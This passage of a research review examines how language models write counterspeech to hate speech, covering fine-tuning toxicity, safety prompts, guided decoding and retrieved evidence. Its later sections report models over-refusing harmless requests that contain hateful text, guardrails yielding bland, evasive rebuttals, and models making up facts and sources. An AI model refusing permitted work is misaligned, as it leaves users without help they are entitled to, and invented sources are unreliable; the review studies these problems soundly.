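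The number of replies is also inconsistent. The paper describes 4,608 replies, or 36 configurations of 128, but the logistic regression uses 6,912, which is 54 configurations. The paper doesn't explain the other 18. They can't be the full set of replies that the team generated with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, as a check, because those would bring the total to 9,216. The team may have tested one and two earlier messages from the thread as separate prompts, since the paper describes this part of the prompt both ways. That would make nine prompts for each of the six models, or 54 configurations, but this is only a guess. The percentages for the seven rated configurations are unaffected, since each is a share of 128 replies, but the 4.7 comes from a set of replies that the paper doesn't fully describe.

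### Did the models copy the person they were answering?

Cima and colleagues' data give little support for what they call toxic priming, in which a model that reads ten past comments by a rude person picks up the rudeness from the prompt and not from its training. Among the models tuned on political threads, 9.9% of replies were toxic without the person's comment history and 7.6% with it. In the logistic regression, the interaction between tuning on political threads and including the history is −0.80, which multiplies the odds of a toxic reply by about 0.45. Tuning on political threads would then multiply those odds by about 2.1 with the history in the prompt, compared with 4.7 without it.

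Other models do copy users' rudeness when their instructions encourage it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that nearly all models imitating real users based on their posts tended to be more toxic than those users. Cima's prompt instead asked for a respectful reply from a moderator who used the history only to adapt the style.

The test is incomplete because every prompt contained the toxic comment, which a model could copy whether or not it saw the author's history. The team compared the linguistic features of the replies with those of the 128 comments, and only the models tuned on political threads had moved closer to the comments (an average distance of 25.4, against about 29 for the untuned and other tuned models). Learning from ordinary Reddit exchanges may have taught these models to match the style of whatever they were answering.

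### Learning from toxic text without becoming toxic

A model trained on text that is both persuasive and rude doesn't have to learn both qualities. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen-2-7B on about 24,000 replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. The replies came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The average persuasiveness was 5.82 out of 10 according to an AI judge, and the average harassment score was 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1.

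During training, the researchers changed the prompt to request rudeness, using instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post", and they left the request out at test time. The reasoning is that if the instruction already makes a rude reply probable, the model can fit the examples without becoming rude by default. The standard alternative is to train with an ordinary prompt and ask for politeness only afterwards. Four of the five instructions they tried lowered harassment more than this alternative did, and more strongly worded instructions worked better.

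The replies also became slightly more persuasive according to the AI judge, although Wichers and colleagues suspect that the judge may rate less toxic text higher. Preliminary experiments suggested that the method works less well with longer training, and applying it to Reddit data without toxic replies made the model worse at following instructions. The team didn't test it on replies to hate speech, but it would be easy to try on Cima's political threads. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a model has to take on the toxicity of persuasive examples to learn from them.

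### Replies that no longer intervene

Toxic replies were a minority even in the worst configuration. Far more often, tuned models stopped writing like moderators. Cima and colleagues label a reply unframed if it has no directive addressed to "you", no explicit appeal to a norm, and no imperative opening. For example, one model answered a comment about the political slogan "red tide" with "I think it's more about the color than anything else."

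The team first considered instruction overload, where the model fails because it has to combine too much information. To test this, they gave an untuned model and one tuned on MultiCONAN and political threads the same inputs, including the thread and the author's history. The tuned model produced unframed replies to 116 of the 128 comments, while the untuned model produced none. Since only the weights differed, overload can't be the main cause.

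The table also supports this, since the same tuned model gave unframed replies 80.5% of the time with nothing added to the prompt. That share rose to 90.6% with the thread and history, so extra context may have a small effect on a tuned model. The untuned model did handle one kind of context badly, cutting off more than half of its replies when the prompt included a summary of the author. The team left those configurations out of this analysis because nobody had rated them. Oddly, the paper's closing discussion still suggests that having to follow several instructions may explain the poor results.

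The training text is again the better explanation. Tuning on MultiCONAN multiplied the odds of an unframed reply by 7.3, and tuning on the political threads multiplied them by another 2.1. MultiCONAN's replies argue against a claim without addressing the person who made it, so a model that learns from them stops writing like a moderator. The paper reports no significant effect for Benchmark-Reddit, but that must be relative to other tuned models, because the model tuned on Benchmark-Reddit alone gave unframed replies 35.9% of the time and the untuned model gave none.

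An unframed reply can still be useful. "Migrants on the whole pay more into public finances than they take out" has none of the three features, yet it directly rebuts a hateful claim. The paper says that the 80% to 90% of replies without a moderator's framing do not function as counterspeech, but the label alone can't show that. The team checked that the label doesn't simply pick out short replies, and found that 82% of tuned models' replies of at least 30 tokens were still unframed. Raters also found unframed replies less suitable as counterspeech, but their preference for a moderator's manner doesn't prove that a plain factual rebuttal would work less well.

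### What the raters preferred

The team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. One group of 2,444 saw only the toxic comment and the reply, while another group of 2,353 also saw the name of the forum, the previous message and a summary of the author. Participants rated replies from all seven configurations on five-point scales. Two questions on persuasion covered whether the reply would get the author to re-engage civilly and whether it would steer the conversation back to civil discourse.

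Cima and colleagues had already reported these ratings in 2024, so the 2026 paper adds new analysis but is not a replication.

In both groups of raters, the untuned models that received context did best. Raters who did not see the context judged the untuned model given the thread and history significantly more likely to persuade the comment's author than the untuned model given only the comment. Among raters who saw the context, the significant improvement was for the untuned model given only the thread. Context therefore gave a real but small advantage, and it is unclear which context helps. All four tuned configurations did worse than the plain untuned model on relevance, suitability, truthfulness and both persuasion questions. Their one advantage was that they tended to sound less machine-written.

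Configurations with lower average toxicity thus had higher average perceived persuasiveness. But the untuned replies were also three to six times as long as the tuned models' replies and much more explicit about their purpose. The untuned reply to a comment calling the Christian god a "genocidal lunatic" greets the author, asks for respect towards all beliefs and proposes building an inclusive community, but doesn't dispute anything in the comment. Many of the tuned models' replies were single sentences that didn't oppose the comment. Raters were mostly choosing between a polite appeal and an offhand remark, neither of which is a forceful rebuttal.

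Individual ratings are very noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance, was between 0.002 and 0.008 for every question. Each reply had about 240 ratings per group, so averages are moderately more dependable than single ratings. A standard formula for the reliability of averages gives about 0.3 to 0.4 for the persuasion questions. With thousands of participants, even a very small difference between configurations can be statistically significant.

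All the raters were also judging the effect on somebody else, since none of them had written the toxic comment, and nobody posted the replies. In the field experiment by Bär and colleagues, replies that a model tailored to each post did no better than stock messages, so a high rating for a tailored reply may not mean it would work in practice.

### Automatic rankings and human rankings

The team had used an automatic ranking to choose which configurations people would rate. The ranking was based on seven measures, including relevance, variety, readability and toxicity. They took the best and worst configuration of each type, plus the plain untuned model. The automatic ranking placed the two untuned configurations with context as the worst of their types, but people rated them highest.

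Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Seven configurations form 21 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 21. Tau was −0.05 between the automatic ranking and the ranking by raters who saw no context, with 10 pairs in the same order and 11 reversed. It was −0.43 between the automatic ranking and the ranking by raters who saw the context, with 6 pairs in the same order and 15 reversed. The two groups of raters agreed much more closely with each other, with a tau of 0.62.

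The paper calls this a marked mismatch. But with only seven configurations, two unrelated rankings would give a tau at least as far from zero as −0.43 about a quarter of the time. It is safer to conclude that the automatic ranking did not predict the human one than that the two were reliably opposed.

The choice of measures explains much of this result. One measure, "adaptation", gives higher scores to replies that differ from those of the plain untuned model, whose replies raters liked. Two others give higher scores to replies that resemble the toxic commenter's vocabulary and writing style, so a model could improve on them by sounding more insulting. Toxicity was only one of the seven measures. Ranking by toxicity alone would have put all three untuned configurations above all four tuned ones, as the raters did for persuasiveness.

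### No toxic reply reached the raters

For each of the seven configurations, people rated only the 20 replies closest to that configuration's average on the automatic measures. This was meant to give typical examples, but it removed the extremes, including every toxic reply, and the highest toxicity score among the 140 rated replies was 0.41. Cima and colleagues checked for this and conclude that the ratings probably understate how badly tuning damaged the replies.

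The ratings show that people preferred the typical replies of less toxic models. They can't show whether there is a trade-off, with people finding a toxic reply more or less persuasive than a civil one, because the sample included no toxic replies. The team has toxic replies from all the tuned models and could cheaply add some to a new survey. They would need to separate the replies that insult the person who wrote the hate speech from those that join in with the abuse.

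### Angry replies

The study's closest thing to a test of harshness is its analysis of emotion. The team used the EmoAtlas tool to score each rated reply for eight emotions, then grouped the replies by the strongest one. Replies dominated by anger scored significantly lower than the others on both persuasion questions (p < 0.05). Those dominated by trust or anticipation had the highest median ratings. Joyful replies also scored fairly low, especially on steering the conversation (p < 0.01), perhaps because cheerfulness seems out of place in an argument. The dominant emotion of the toxic comment made no significant difference.

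Raters did not reward anger, at least in mild forms, but their ratings may reflect differences between the models rather than the emotions themselves. Untuned replies are full of phrases about respect and working together, which a tool like this probably labels as trust, and the angry replies may have come mostly from tuned models that people rated lower for other reasons. The paper doesn't compare angry and calm replies from the same configuration, which would separate the two explanations. There is reason to expect a smaller effect in such a comparison, because features of the moderator's style, such as imperatives, correlated strongly with the average suitability ratings of the seven configurations (0.93 for imperatives), but the correlations within a configuration were below 0.20.

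In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied tone more directly. They used GPT-5 to write replies to hateful posts from the Chinese platform Zhihu in eight styles, each combining a positive or negative tone, an appeal to reason or emotion, and a question or statement. The 52 participants, who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent, each saw all eight styles. Appeals to reason did relatively well, especially in a positive tone, and the choice between reason and emotion mattered more consistently than tone did.

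In this design, one model wrote every reply in a set style, so differences between models can't be mistaken for effects of emotion. The design still doesn't test insults. Wang and colleagues first asked GPT-5 for a "hostile" tone, but changed the wording to "sharply critical or emotionally intense" to avoid excessively toxic replies.

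## Safety guardrails and the strength of the argument

Guardrails are safety training or instructions that make a model avoid or refuse harmful text. Developers add them to reduce toxicity, but they could also weaken replies to hate speech. A model may refuse the request because it contains hate, make only a general appeal to respect, or avoid the claim it should rebut.

*Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) compared replies from one model with and without a safety instruction. Raters found the replies without the instruction better argued and about equally polite. The guardrail therefore weakened the arguments, but the experiment doesn't show a trade-off between argument strength and toxicity, which would require the better-argued replies to be more toxic.

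### The posts and the safety instruction

The hateful messages came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The team wanted messages that made an argument, so they took the 350 longest of 1,119 in an existing dataset and ended up with 227 that had at least one premise and a conclusion. GPT-3.5 extracted these parts, and two annotators checked them and marked which parts were hateful and which part was easiest to attack. Another model generated a description of the stereotype each message implied, such as "Immigrants are inferior to whites", and the annotators corrected its mistakes.

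Bonaldi and colleagues generated the replies with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, an open model from 2023. They chose it because they knew of no safety tuning in it. It gave unsafe answers to 64 of 113 prompts designed to elicit harmful text. Its successor, v0.2, did so for only 20, so they suspected that v0.2 had undeclared safety tuning. The guardrail was Mistral's own safety prompt, which tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content" and to promote "fairness and positivity".

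Changing only the prompt isolates its effect, but this tests an instruction rather than safety training. The wording may also matter a lot, because the prompt discourages negativity and a rebuttal is negative by nature. A guardrail that ruled out only insults might weaken the argument less.

The model had to answer in at most two sentences. In one condition it replied to the whole message, and in the others it focused on the hateful parts, the weakest part or the implied stereotype. If the message were "Immigrants take more than they pay in, therefore we should close the border" (an invented example), the model could dispute the premise about money, the conclusion about the border, or the unstated idea that immigrants are parasites.

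### Better arguments in a similar tone

Seventeen graduate-level volunteers gave 285 sets of ratings to 235 replies. They scored cogency, or argumentative strength, as 1 for a reply with no relevant reason, 3 for one sound reason and 5 for several. Suitableness combined politeness with whether the reply defended the group under attack. The team also ran all 1,626 replies through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores 11 kinds of harm, and subtracted the highest score from 1 to get a safety score.

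| Measure | With guardrail | Without guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (1–5) | 3.043 | 3.377 |
| Relevance (1–5) | 3.622 | 3.861 |
| Informativeness (1–5) | 2.126 | 2.131 |
| Suitableness (1–5) | 4.591 | 4.590 |
| Safety (0–1) | 0.989 | 0.985 |

Raters scored replies without the guardrail as more cogent, by an average of about a third of a step on the scale. The p-value is 0.017, but correcting for the four qualities rated would raise it to about 0.07, and agreement between raters was only fair to moderate. A classifier trained to judge counterarguments also gave the replies without the guardrail higher scores (4.00 against 3.86), so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

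Removing the guardrail showed almost no sign of worsening the tone. Suitableness was the same, and the safety score fell by only 0.004. Bonaldi and colleagues also read replies and found that those without the guardrail were more direct but rarely toxic. The suitableness scale could hide a small change in tone, because a slightly ruder reply might score just as well if it defended the group more clearly. The moderation tool would probably catch serious abuse but might miss condescension.

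In this experiment, the guardrail weakened the arguments and barely made the replies more polite. It may have been redundant, since a request for counterspeech already implies a civil answer. Guardrails help mostly with other requests, such as the 64 prompts that the unguarded model answered unsafely. Bonaldi and colleagues don't recommend removing guardrails altogether, and they want people to check the model's replies before anyone uses them.

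The stronger replies were not more factual. Both groups averaged about 2 for informativeness, a score that means a reply contains one piece of information that is incomplete or partly wrong. No one measured whether the replies changed readers' minds. If factual claims drive persuasion, as they seemed to in the long conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the gain in cogency might not make the replies much more persuasive.

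### Telling the model what to attack

The guardrail did most of its damage when the model had no particular target. These are the cogency ratings for each type of prompt:

| Part to attack | With guardrail | Without guardrail | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 2.778 | 3.533 | 0.755 |
| Hateful parts | 3.056 | 3.286 | 0.230 |
| Weakest part | 3.033 | 3.221 | 0.188 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.274 | 3.483 | 0.209 |

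Only the difference for the whole message was significant (p = 0.014), and it is based on 68 ratings. With the guardrail in place, directing the model to the implied stereotype recovered about two thirds of the lost cogency. So the guarded model seems to have been able to produce arguments, but often didn't unless the prompt gave it a stereotype to rebut. Such prompts are useful for anyone who can't remove a model's guardrails.

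Bonaldi and colleagues conclude that replies attacking the stereotype or the hateful parts of a message score higher on every human rating than replies attacking the whole message. Cogency is a slight exception, since replies to the hateful parts averaged 3.173 over both settings and replies to the whole message averaged 3.175. The clearest benefit was in relevance, which rose from 3.50 for the whole message to 3.98 for the hateful parts (p = 0.027).

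The team also regrouped the replies by whether they attacked a premise or a conclusion. Attacks on premises were more informative (2.53 against 1.71) but had the lowest suitableness of any group, at 4.37. Their suitableness was 4.54 with the guardrail and 4.24 without it. This is the closest the experiment comes to a trade-off, but it involves only 41 ratings and the difference was not significant. It deserves a larger test because factual rebuttals dispute false premises.

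### Where the blandness comes from

Guarded replies contained more stock appeals, such as "we should strive to" and "it is important to". Bonaldi and colleagues found 58.6% of these phrases in the guarded half of the replies, about 1.4 times as many as in the unguarded half. The unguarded model also used them often.

One message claimed that no amount of aid could civilise a certain group. The guarded reply called this harmful and unethical, said that it ignored social and historical factors, and ended with an appeal for a more just society. It took four sentences, despite the limit of two. The unguarded reply kept to two sentences, denying that the group was uncivilised and arguing that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. It answered the claim more directly, but neither reply cited evidence.

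The guarded reply reads a little like a refusal addressed to the person who posted the message. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes model refusals as firm and justified on ethical grounds, with little of the softening people use when they say no. The safety prompt may make this style more likely even when the model complies, though neither study tests that.

The guarded replies scored lower on relevance. This is weak evidence that they also avoided the hateful claim, because raters gave the top relevance score only to replies that referred to a specific detail of the message. But the difference in relevance was not significant, and the team didn't count how often replies restated the claim.

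Models without safety guardrails can also give vague replies. *Machines Against Rage*, a doctoral thesis (Bonaldi, 2025), describes experiments with GPT-2, a 2019 model with no safety training. After it was tuned on MultiCONAN, its replies scored only about 2.6 out of 5 for how specifically they answered the message. When the training data left out the group under attack, the score fell to between 2.1 and 2.2.

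The thesis traces part of this blandness to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Replies were more specific when GPT-2 spread its attention more evenly (correlation 0.42). With one method of choosing words, adding a training-loss term that rewarded an even spread raised specificity for the left-out groups from 2.10 to 2.29. Some blandness therefore comes from relying too much on a few familiar words, and removing a safety prompt wouldn't fix that.

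### Model size and ChatGPT's advantage

*On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (Saha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compared models without tuning them on counterspeech or showing them examples. It tested three sizes each of GPT-2, DialoGPT and FLAN-T5, along with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Separate classifiers scored whether each reply looked like counterspeech, whether it was an argument and how toxic it was. The table shows the smallest and largest versions, and the first two scores come from replies to MultiCONAN's messages.

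| Model (parameters) | Counterspeech | Argument | Toxicity, MultiCONAN | Toxicity, CONAN | Toxicity, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117 million) | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 (762 million) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| DialoGPT (117 million) | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DialoGPT (762 million) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| FLAN-T5 (80 million) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
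| FLAN-T5 (750 million) | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The abstract reports that toxicity increases with model size, but the table clearly supports this only for GPT-2, whose toxicity barely rose on CONAN. DialoGPT's medium-sized version was less toxic than the smaller and larger versions on MultiCONAN and CONAN. FLAN-T5's toxicity stayed level or fell slightly as model size increased. On MultiCONAN, the larger GPT-2 was more toxic but no better at counterspeech or argument.

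The prompts may explain GPT-2's pattern. Saha and colleagues gave it only the hateful message, with no instruction to oppose it, and GPT-2 is built to continue the text it receives. A larger version may be better at continuing a hateful message with more hateful text. If so, the result reflects how well a model imitates its input and wouldn't carry over to a model that follows instructions. All of these models are also very small by current standards.

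ChatGPT's system message described it as an assistant "that generates counterspeech", so part of its large lead comes from knowing the task. It also differed from the other models in size and in its training to follow instructions. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much safety training contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same prompt to one model before and after safety training.

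The small GPT-2 was less toxic than ChatGPT on all three datasets in the table, which contradicts the abstract's claim that ChatGPT was best on every measure. ChatGPT's replies were also the hardest to read and the least varied, and on real posts from Reddit and Gab they scored lowest as counterarguments to the specific message. The low counterargument scores may mean that ChatGPT condemns hate fluently without engaging with it, but this evidence is weak because the counterargument classifier had an F1 of only 0.62.

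These scores also couldn't have shown a benefit from rudeness, because Saha and colleagues labelled hostile counterspeech as *not* counterspeech when they trained the counterspeech classifier. A rude reply would tend to score lower however well it argued. Still, ChatGPT's strong results agree with the GPT models' scores in the CoARL comparison.

### Refusal in newer models

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so a model may learn to refuse in response to harmless features of those requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these features refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A request for counterspeech is likely to contain some, since it normally includes the hateful message. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a similar task, where models refuse to rewrite hate speech in milder words because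 the input is toxic.

Refusals in counterspeech seem to have become rare since Llama 2, which left many replies empty in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R7B, with three prompts each, on 5,003 messages from MultiCONAN and 2,000 hateful or abusive tweets. The reported rates imply only 21 refusals in about 63,000 replies. All came from Command R7B in response to tweets, and sexist slurs seemed to trigger them.

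The researchers found refusals by searching for common phrases, so they may have missed less obvious evasions. For example, Command R7B sometimes answered as if it were the victim of the abuse, which is neither a refusal nor counterspeech.

Models still refuse other tasks that involve hate speech. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that GPT-5 refused 22.16% of the samples in a test of hate-speech detection with text and images. A framework that recast the task as judging the material cut refusals to 6.54%. Classifying a hateful image differs from replying to a hateful post, but the drop suggests that refusals depend heavily on how the request presents the hate.

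*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on harmless requests that look harmful. The models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in the newer and harder FalseReject. A separate classifier run by the provider blocks some requests before the model can judge them, so changing the model's training objective would not help with those.

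### Long, upbeat and still generic

Blandness has been harder to remove than refusal. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's replies to MultiCONAN averaged 72 words, compared with 25 for the expert replies, and asking for compassion raised the model's average to 101. One classifier labelled 96% of the plain-prompt replies positive, against 33% of the experts'. A second classifier gave much lower figures, 37% and 7%, but the model's replies were still positive far more often. Curiosity was among the most common emotions only in the expert replies, perhaps because experts more often ask the author a question.

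A cheerful reply can still contain a good argument, but Ngueajio and colleagues did not rate argument quality. They did run a hate classifier, which flagged 3.0% of GPT-4o-mini's plain replies to MultiCONAN and 0.2% of Llama's. Many flagged replies had quoted the hateful claim to refute it, so Llama's low figure could mean either that it was more careful or that it avoided the claims.

Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) used structured prompts to have GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral answer conspiracy theories with strategies from psychological research. The replies were often generic, repetitive or superficial, and the models frequently made up facts and sources. Asking only for more substance may therefore lead models to add false claims to their replies.

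Giving the model specific information looks more promising. Chang, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) report in *Beyond Generic Responses* that information about the targeted group made replies more relevant, even those from Llama 3. This fits the finding that Mistral's replies with safety guardrails improved most when the prompt named the implied stereotype.

None of these newer studies repeats the comparison by Bonaldi and colleagues on a current model. A good replication would use three prompts: one with no guardrail, one that forbids only insults, and one that forbids insults and also asks for positivity. If only the third prompt weakened the arguments, the cause would be the demand for positivity, not the ban on insults.

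## Lowering toxicity without retraining: guided decoding and retrieved evidence

Like a safety prompt, guided decoding and retrieval change a model's replies without changing its weights. Guided decoding adjusts the probability of each word as the model writes. Retrieval looks up evidence and adds it to the prompt. Best-of-*k* selection also leaves the weights alone, but it only chooses among finished replies. Guided decoding made replies somewhat less toxic, though nobody tested whether they stayed persuasive. Retrieved evidence made replies seem more persuasive, but their toxicity was already too low to fall much.

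### Reweighting each word

In *CounterGeDi*, Saha, Singh and colleagues (2022) used DialoGPT, the older dialogue model that Hengle and colleagues also compared with CoARL. They first tuned it on counterspeech with the ordinary likelihood objective, then left it unchanged and guided its output with separate GPT-2 models, one for each attribute, such as politeness, non-toxicity or joy.

Each guide can write in two modes, for example toxic and non-toxic. Comparing how probable the reply so far would be in each mode gives the probability that the text has the desired attribute $c$. The system combines this with the generator's own probability for the next word $x_t$, given the words before it, $x_{<t}$:

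$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\;\propto\;P_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P_\theta(c\mid x_t,x_{<t})^{\omega}$$

Here $P_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the generator, $P_\theta$ comes from the guide, and the weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the guide influences the result. If there are several guides, the system multiplies by one such term for each guide.

As an invented example, suppose the reply so far is "That claim is", which both modes find equally probable, and only two words can follow. With $\omega = 1$, the calculation is:

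| Next word | Generator | Non-toxic mode | Toxic mode | Probability of non-toxic | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | 0.4 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| idiotic | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The generator alone was more likely to produce "idiotic", but the guided system produces "false" 86% of the time. With $\omega = 0.3$, the weight the team gave the non-toxic guide when combining three guides, it would produce "false" only 56% of the time.

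This is the same formula as the exact solution for reward tuning, with the logarithm of the guide's probability as the reward and $1/\omega$ in place of $\beta$. But guided decoding applies it to one word at a time, so it can't account for how the sentence will end.

The guides evaluate only the reply, not the hateful message. In "calling them invaders is unacceptable", a guide might steer the generator away from "invaders" before it reaches "unacceptable", the word that makes the sentence a rebuttal. The guide would have come too late for this example, because the team let DialoGPT write the first ten tokens of every reply unguided. The toxicity guide was also the weakest classifier of the six, with an F1 of 0.60, compared with at least 0.93 for politeness and the emotions.

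### Gains and side effects

The team tested versions of DialoGPT tuned on CONAN and on the Reddit and Gab parts of Qian and colleagues' benchmark. In the table, toxicity is 1 minus a separate classifier's confidence that a reply is non-toxic. Similarity is word overlap with the reference reply (BLEU-2), and fluency is a classifier's score for grammar. The team did not report every score for every guide.

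| Tuned on | Guides | Toxicity | Politeness (0–7) | Similarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONAN | None | 0.36 | 3.91 | 12.7 | 0.78 |
| | Non-toxic | 0.32 | | 13.8 | 0.83 |
| | Polite | | 4.54 | 12.1 | 0.72 |
| | Joy, polite, non-toxic | 0.26 | 4.13 | 13.4 | 0.79 |
| Reddit | None | 0.18 | 5.24 | 6.9 | 0.75 |
| | Non-toxic | 0.13 | | 8.1 | 0.72 |
| | Polite | | 6.05 | 7.8 | 0.77 |
| | Joy, polite, non-toxic | 0.11 | 5.79 | 8.3 | 0.81 |
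| Gab | None | 0.19 | 5.14 | 7.7 | 0.80 |
| | Non-toxic | 0.15 | | 8.7 | 0.85 |
| | Polite | | 6.11 | 8.3 | 0.82 |
| | Joy, polite, non-toxic | 0.13 | 5.68 | 8.8 | 0.85 |

The non-toxic guide lowered toxicity by 11% to 28%. The table shows no consistent loss of fluency for the non-toxic and polite guides, although Saha and colleagues report that control slightly reduces fluency. The joy guide did lower fluency on all three datasets when used alone.

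The non-toxic guide added little to the joy and politeness guides. With only those two, toxicity was 0.27, 0.13 and 0.15 on the three datasets, as low as or lower than with the non-toxic guide alone. Adding the non-toxic guide reduced toxicity by only another 0.01 or 0.02. Most of the combined system's reduction therefore came from making replies more cheerful and polite, though cheerful replies can lack substance.

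In one printed example, the unguided model replied to a post containing a slur for disabled people by objecting to the slur. The version guided towards joy ended with "peace out and cool weather. keep hydrated npcs", which does not oppose the post. The similarity score was about the same or higher in most of the guided versions, so it did not capture this kind of loss.

Replies guided toward anger, politeness and non-toxicity at once were slightly less toxic than unguided replies on all three datasets. This combination might have made replies firm without being abusive, but their anger scores hardly differed from those of unguided replies, apparently because the other two guides cancelled out the anger.

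Human raters compared 20 sets of replies per dataset for each attribute and found the politeness-guided replies more polite (3.50 against 2.66 out of 5 on Reddit, for example). The team left non-toxicity out of this evaluation because the scores with and without the guide differed little. The raters did not score argument quality or persuasiveness.

The method takes extra computation for every word, since each guide also has to score the candidates. It needs labelled examples of each attribute (the politeness guide was trained on more than a million posts), although these don't have to be counterspeech. It also needs the generator's probabilities for the next word, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide in full.

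### Adding evidence to the prompt

Retrieval changes the information the model receives without changing how it chooses words. In *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) built what they call the first complete retrieval-based system for counterspeech, because existing models gave generic replies and could invent plausible but false arguments.

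Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, built a larger one from 32,792 United Nations and European Union documents, split into about 3.2 million short paragraphs. For each hateful message, the system finds the three most similar paragraphs, and a language model summarises each in two sentences. The same model then uses the summaries to write a reply of at most two sentences. They tested this with four models on all 5,003 messages in MultiCONAN, and also had each model reply without evidence.

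Twenty-six volunteers rated the replies to ten of the messages. They judged whether each reply was likely to change someone's perspective and scored its cogency and factuality from 1 to 3. The harm score in the last column is 1 minus the safety score from OpenAI's moderation tool, averaged over all the messages. Each cell gives the result without evidence and then with it.

| Model | Rated effective | Cogency | Factuality | Harm score |
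|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% → 76% | 2.49 → 2.53 | 2.14 → 2.50 | 0.013 → 0.028 |
| Command R7B | 46% → 66% | 2.25 → 2.48 | 1.85 → 2.25 | 0.012 → 0.026 |
| Mistral 7B | 42% → 60% | 2.11 → 2.30 | 1.77 → 2.16 | 0.008 → 0.021 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% → 73% | 2.32 → 2.55 | 1.89 → 2.41 | 0.007 → 0.018 |

For every model, evidence raised the share of replies rated effective, with the overall share rising from 53% to 69%. When the volunteers picked the best of nine replies to a message, they chose one with evidence 72% of the time. They rated the MultiCONAN reply, which was among the nine, effective only 18% of the time.

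Toxicity could not have fallen much, because the harm scores without evidence were already about 0.01. They roughly doubled or tripled with evidence, but stayed below 0.03. Damo and colleagues attribute the rise to noise in the retrieved text. Replies with evidence might also score higher because they more often name the prejudice they are rebutting. The volunteers noticed no change in tone, since their combined rating for grammar and lack of offensive language stayed practically the same.

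The human result is the best evidence in this group of studies that a reply can become more effective without becoming rude, but ten messages are a small sample, and length may explain part of the preference. In a separate test on 80 messages, GPT-4o-mini's replies grew from 35 tokens to 89 with three paragraphs of evidence, though another row for the same setting gives 54. Two model judges scored the replies' persuasiveness at 4.73 without evidence and 4.75 with it. These scores may have been too close to the maximum of 5 to show an improvement, and one of the judges was GPT-4o-mini itself.

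The printed rating guidelines also swap the scales for cogency and factuality, so the cogency scale counts new pieces of information and the factuality scale counts sound reasons. The worked examples have them right, so it is unclear which version the volunteers followed. Both ratings rose for every model, so the swap doesn't change the direction of the result.

Volunteers from the targeted groups, whom counterspeech is supposed to defend, rated fewer of the models' replies effective than other volunteers did, but evidence raised their ratings more. They rated 49% of replies effective without evidence and 68% with it, compared with 62% and 71% for other volunteers. (The paper's figures for replies without evidence are lower because they include replies from MultiCONAN.)

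Retrieved text doesn't always contain a rebuttal, however. One message claimed that Jews control Hollywood. GPT-4o-mini's reply with retrieved evidence compared the claim to *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and called for a "more nuanced understanding" of the film industry. The historical reference improves on the reply without evidence, which only warned against stereotypes, but neither reply includes facts about who runs the studios. UN and EU documents are probably more useful for describing prejudice than for refuting a specific claim.

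Other teams search news and the web instead. *Fact-based Counter Narrative Generation to Combat Hate Speech* (Wilk et al., 2025) reports an average factuality score of 0.915 for a system that includes web search, compared with 0.741 for the best of three competing systems. Wilk et al. used a language model to score persuasion.

Damo and colleagues estimate that retrieval takes up to 39 times as much computation, but they compare the total for runs with three search methods to a single run without retrieval. With a single search method, their figures imply about 9 to 19 times as much computation for the open models. With GPT-4o-mini, retrieval raised the cost of all 5,003 replies from $0.16 to $1.22, so cost is unlikely to prevent its use.

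### Searching only when a claim can be checked

Evidence is little help against a plain insult, so FIRE, the system in *Counter with Evidence!*, sorts hateful messages into five categories before replying: misinformation, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, dehumanising language, and other expressions of hatred that make no factual claim. It uses two copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, neither tuned for the task.

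A small search model first finds similar messages in an annotated dataset. The first Qwen3 model uses these examples to identify the target and category and write a search query. The system searches the web only if the message is categorized as misinformation, a stereotype or a conspiracy theory. The second model writes the reply from the analysis, the examples and any evidence. In a check on 482 messages, the first model chose the right category 70% of the time, so some false claims presumably get a reply without a search.

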